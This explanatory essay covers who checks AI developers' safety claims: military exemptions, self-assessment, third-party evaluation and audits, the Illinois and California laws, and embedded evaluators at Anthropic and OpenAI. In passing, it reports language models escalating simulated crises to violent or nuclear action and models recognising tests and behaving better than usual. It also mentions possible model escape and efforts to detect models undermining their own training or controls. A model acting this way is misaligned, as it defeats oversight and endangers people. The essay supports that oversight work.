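Some secrecy is unavoidable. An enemy could learn from a published test report how to fool a targeting system. Cheverton points out that even a list of the civilian models behind military tools could help hostile governments. Defenders of the exemption also argue that armed forces already answer to commanders, military courts and international law, and that a civilian regulator would know little about weapons. They worry that Europeans could be less safe if safety assessments slowed Europe's armies but not Russia's.

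In a paper sponsored by the defence AI company PrimerAI, Cheverton nevertheless warns armed forces against relying on exemptions. They increasingly buy the same general models as everyone else, so civilian rules determine which models they can get and at what price. She recommends that they adopt civilian safety tools and standards where possible, since military and civilian drones, for example, may have to share airspace.

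The argument about rivals also works in the other direction, because competition can tempt armies to cut corners, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each played the leaders of countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1, found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Simulations in which nobody can die are weak evidence of how a real command would use a model's advice, and all these models are now old. But the results are a good reason for someone outside the chain of command to test current models before an army relies on them in a crisis.

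Secrecy justifies keeping the results of such tests from the public, but not doing without independent tests, since inspectors with security clearances already examine other secret programmes. The case for exemption is strongest for decisions about targets and operations, where the law of armed conflict has detailed rules. It is much weaker for keeping a model under control and preventing theft of its parameters. A model that escaped from a military laboratory could attack the same hospitals and power stations as one that escaped from a company, and the law of armed conflict does not require anyone to test the laboratory's defences beforehand.

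## Who checks what developers say about their models?

Developers still do most of the checking themselves. The European Commission can demand access to a model for its own tests, but the British and American testing bodies need the developer's consent. California and New York don't require any outside check. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but only of whether a developer keeps to its own safety framework, which may be weak evidence that its models are safe. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies, on terms the companies largely set.

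### Four checks on one claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model "cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon." The developer's own staff can test this claim (self-assessment), and so can a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute or an independent organisation (third-party evaluation). An auditor instead compares the claim with the company's records and with a law or the company's framework. How much each can confirm depends on what they can see.

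| Check | By asking the model questions | With access to its parameters | With internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | What it can do without its safeguards | Whether staff ran every test they planned |
| Government testing | The same, with questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons | Whether refusals hide an ability that worries weapons experts | Whether the developer left out a worrying result |
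| Third-party evaluation | Whether the developer's results hold up with different questions | Whether refusals hide an ability the developer missed | Whether the developer's own tests were good enough |
| Audit | Very little | Very little, unless the audit includes tests | Whether the developer tested as promised and described the results truthfully |

An evaluator who can only ask a model questions might pose as a student and ask how to grow and modify a dangerous virus. If the model refuses, the evaluator knows that its safeguards stopped those particular requests. The model may still contain the information, and someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could extract it.

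An evaluator with access to a model's parameters can train it a little further so that it stops refusing, then repeat the questions. This shows whether the model lacks the information or was only refusing to give it. The evaluator can also look inside the model for signs that it detects the test and is behaving better than usual.

Internal records can reveal what no test of the model would. If the developer ran its virus test five times, got one alarming result and reported only the other four, the test logs would show it. Records could also show whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, or whether an employee objected to the claim before publication.

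The word "meaningful" makes the claim hard to check even with full access. One way to test it is to give beginners a laboratory task, let half of them use the model and half only an internet search, and compare how they do. Someone still has to decide how big a difference counts as meaningful, and so far that is usually the developer. Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that no test can establish that a model "cannot" do something.

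Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise that they are being tested. It argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from wider access. Its argument also applies to the biological claim, because staff may use a version with fewer safeguards than the one outsiders test.

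### When must a developer use outsiders?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but they can do this themselves. Signatories to the Code of Practice must use outside evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. According to CSIS, the first covers a model that is similar to an existing one considered safe enough. The second applies when the developer cannot find adequate experts.

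Companies complained that this went beyond the act, while Bengio insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". The second exception is more worrying, because it lets a shortage of evaluators excuse a developer from arranging an independent check.

California's governor vetoed a much stronger bill, *SB 1047*, which would have required yearly independent audits from January 2026. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so auditors would have applied a rule written by legislators.

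Later bills kept less of this. Lawmakers removed SB 53's requirement for an outside evaluator before the final vote, and New York's lawmakers dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. On outside checks, both laws and a Massachusetts bill require developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A Michigan bill would make an outside check compulsory, but it was not close to passing in June 2026.

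Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law.

### An Illinois audit from start to finish

The duty applies only to large frontier developers. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, it begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

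Each year the developer must hire an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks and public statements. That includes following the framework, publishing risk summaries for new models, sending the state summaries about internal use, and not making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they are in other parts of the act.

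The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it can make the auditor read them on its premises, limit note-taking and forbid copies.

Suppose the developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. The auditor finds that for one of three models, the biologists finished two weeks after the launch. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe the late test if it is a material deviation, explain the reason for it and make any recommendations for improvement. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, such as whether the executive responsible for safety had the authority to delay the launch, and a description of the auditor's methods. The lead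 auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a copy, which it can redact on the same grounds as in California. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. Officials who might want to act on a bad finding may therefore not see the passage that explains it, unless they obtain the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit.

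A developer that receives a bad audit finding does not have to accept the recommendations or withdraw the model. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer has broken its own framework or failed to have an audit done, since both are violations.

For the biological claim, an audit report with no violations would mean that the developer had run the tests it promised and described them fairly. The claim could still be wrong if the tests were poor. Under the ban on misleading statements, an auditor who found that the company's own logs contradicted its claim could report a violation, even if the framework was vague.

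### California's assessors and its register

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but on 9 September 2026 it enacted two laws about who might carry them out. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants would have to prove their expertise and explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

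No company has to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore pay for an audit partly to help defend itself against such lawsuits.

An earlier version of the bill was more ambitious. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a standards commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", neither of which is in the enacted law. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still called it a landmark. In his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he argued that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

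The second law regulates the auditors' conduct. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or carrying out the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

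Legislators weakened the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. It replaces the second rule with a general ban on auditing a company if the auditor has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. Licensed accountants, who already answer to their own state board, are exempt from some requirements if they meet certain conditions.

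California's timetable does not fit well with Illinois's. When a developer looks for its first Illinois auditor at the start of 2028, California will have only just published its criteria for expert organisations, and the register may still be a year away.

### What could make an audit weak?

The first problem is finding qualified auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The organisations that know frontier models best, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, are small and mostly non-profit. Large accounting firms have thousands of auditors, but few could judge whether a virology test was any good. Illinois lets an auditor bring in outside experts, so the two groups could work together, but they would have to compete for the same few specialists with developers,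 which can pay far more.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if they hope the company will hire them again next year, even when their fee doesn't depend on what they find. Financial auditing has the same weakness. In the year before fraud at the energy company Enron came to light, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from other work for the company than from auditing its accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Illinois has no such inspector for AI audits, but it already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, and it could pay for state-chosen auditors in the same way.

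There is also no agreed standard for these audits, so two careful auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether a company had done enough. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in accounting but not in AI safety. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their work on AI, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities in virology. China's security assessment has numerical pass marks, mostly for prohibited content. The EU's AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised standard for their models, and the Code lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

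The most serious weakness is that the auditor measures the developer against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose one company promises three biological tests by outside experts and completes two, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs one quick test. The first company has been more careful, but it is more likely to get a bad report. Such audits would give lawyers another reason to keep the promises vague. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would address this for the largest developers by having licensed verifiers judge the framework itself.

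### Security, cost and immature methods

Companies are reasonably worried about letting auditors in, because every outsider who can see a model's parameters or the details of a biological test is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It treats this as a reason to show the information to trusted evaluators, who can then publish their conclusions. The Illinois rules on reading documents at the company's offices make a similar compromise, although an auditor who cannot take proper notes will work more slowly and may miss things.

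Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies that Illinois covers, which all earn more than $500 million a year. A yearly audit also does not delay the release of a model. The public cost is modest too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditors' register.

Immature auditing methods are a better reason to hesitate, because a bad audit can reassure people who ought to be worried. The Chamber of Commerce called California's register premature because there were no objective standards for auditors to apply, according to an AI-generated summary of a July 2025 hearing (Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025)). That objection is fair for tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers are still arguing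 about. It applies much less to checking whether a company ran a test on the day it said it did, which an auditor can do with logs and interviews.

Better methods could also take a long time to arrive, since few firms will train auditors before audits are required. Illinois has given companies and auditors almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. That is enough time to train people and agree on some basic procedures, but probably not to resolve the scientific questions.

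### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work within the company with roughly the access of an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer they assess, which would rule Accenture out. It is less clear whether Illinois would accept Accenture as Anthropic's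 auditor, because the act bans a "financial interest in the other party" without defining it.

METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as employees and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to black out certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, which would be well placed to examine the claim about biological weapons.

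OpenAI's programme had a worse start. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would damage the programme whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who feel free to speak can tell evaluators which records to ask for.

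On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that will take part in its first embedded assessments (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

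Apollo will have much deeper access to OpenAI than most outsiders have had. It will get relevant code, data and the results of training runs, and can query unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

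This is still much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

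Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House Accord, but not Altman's September promise. That seems right, since evaluators who can speak only to approved staff and have no access to the company chat are not working much like employees.

The four announced assignments mainly cover whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None covers biological weapons, so a claim like the one above would still depend on OpenAI's own tests and on any other outsiders it invited to check them.

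Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its report should be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was not allowed to look for one. OpenAI can still limit how much evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions, and has no legal duty to invite Apollo back after the four months.
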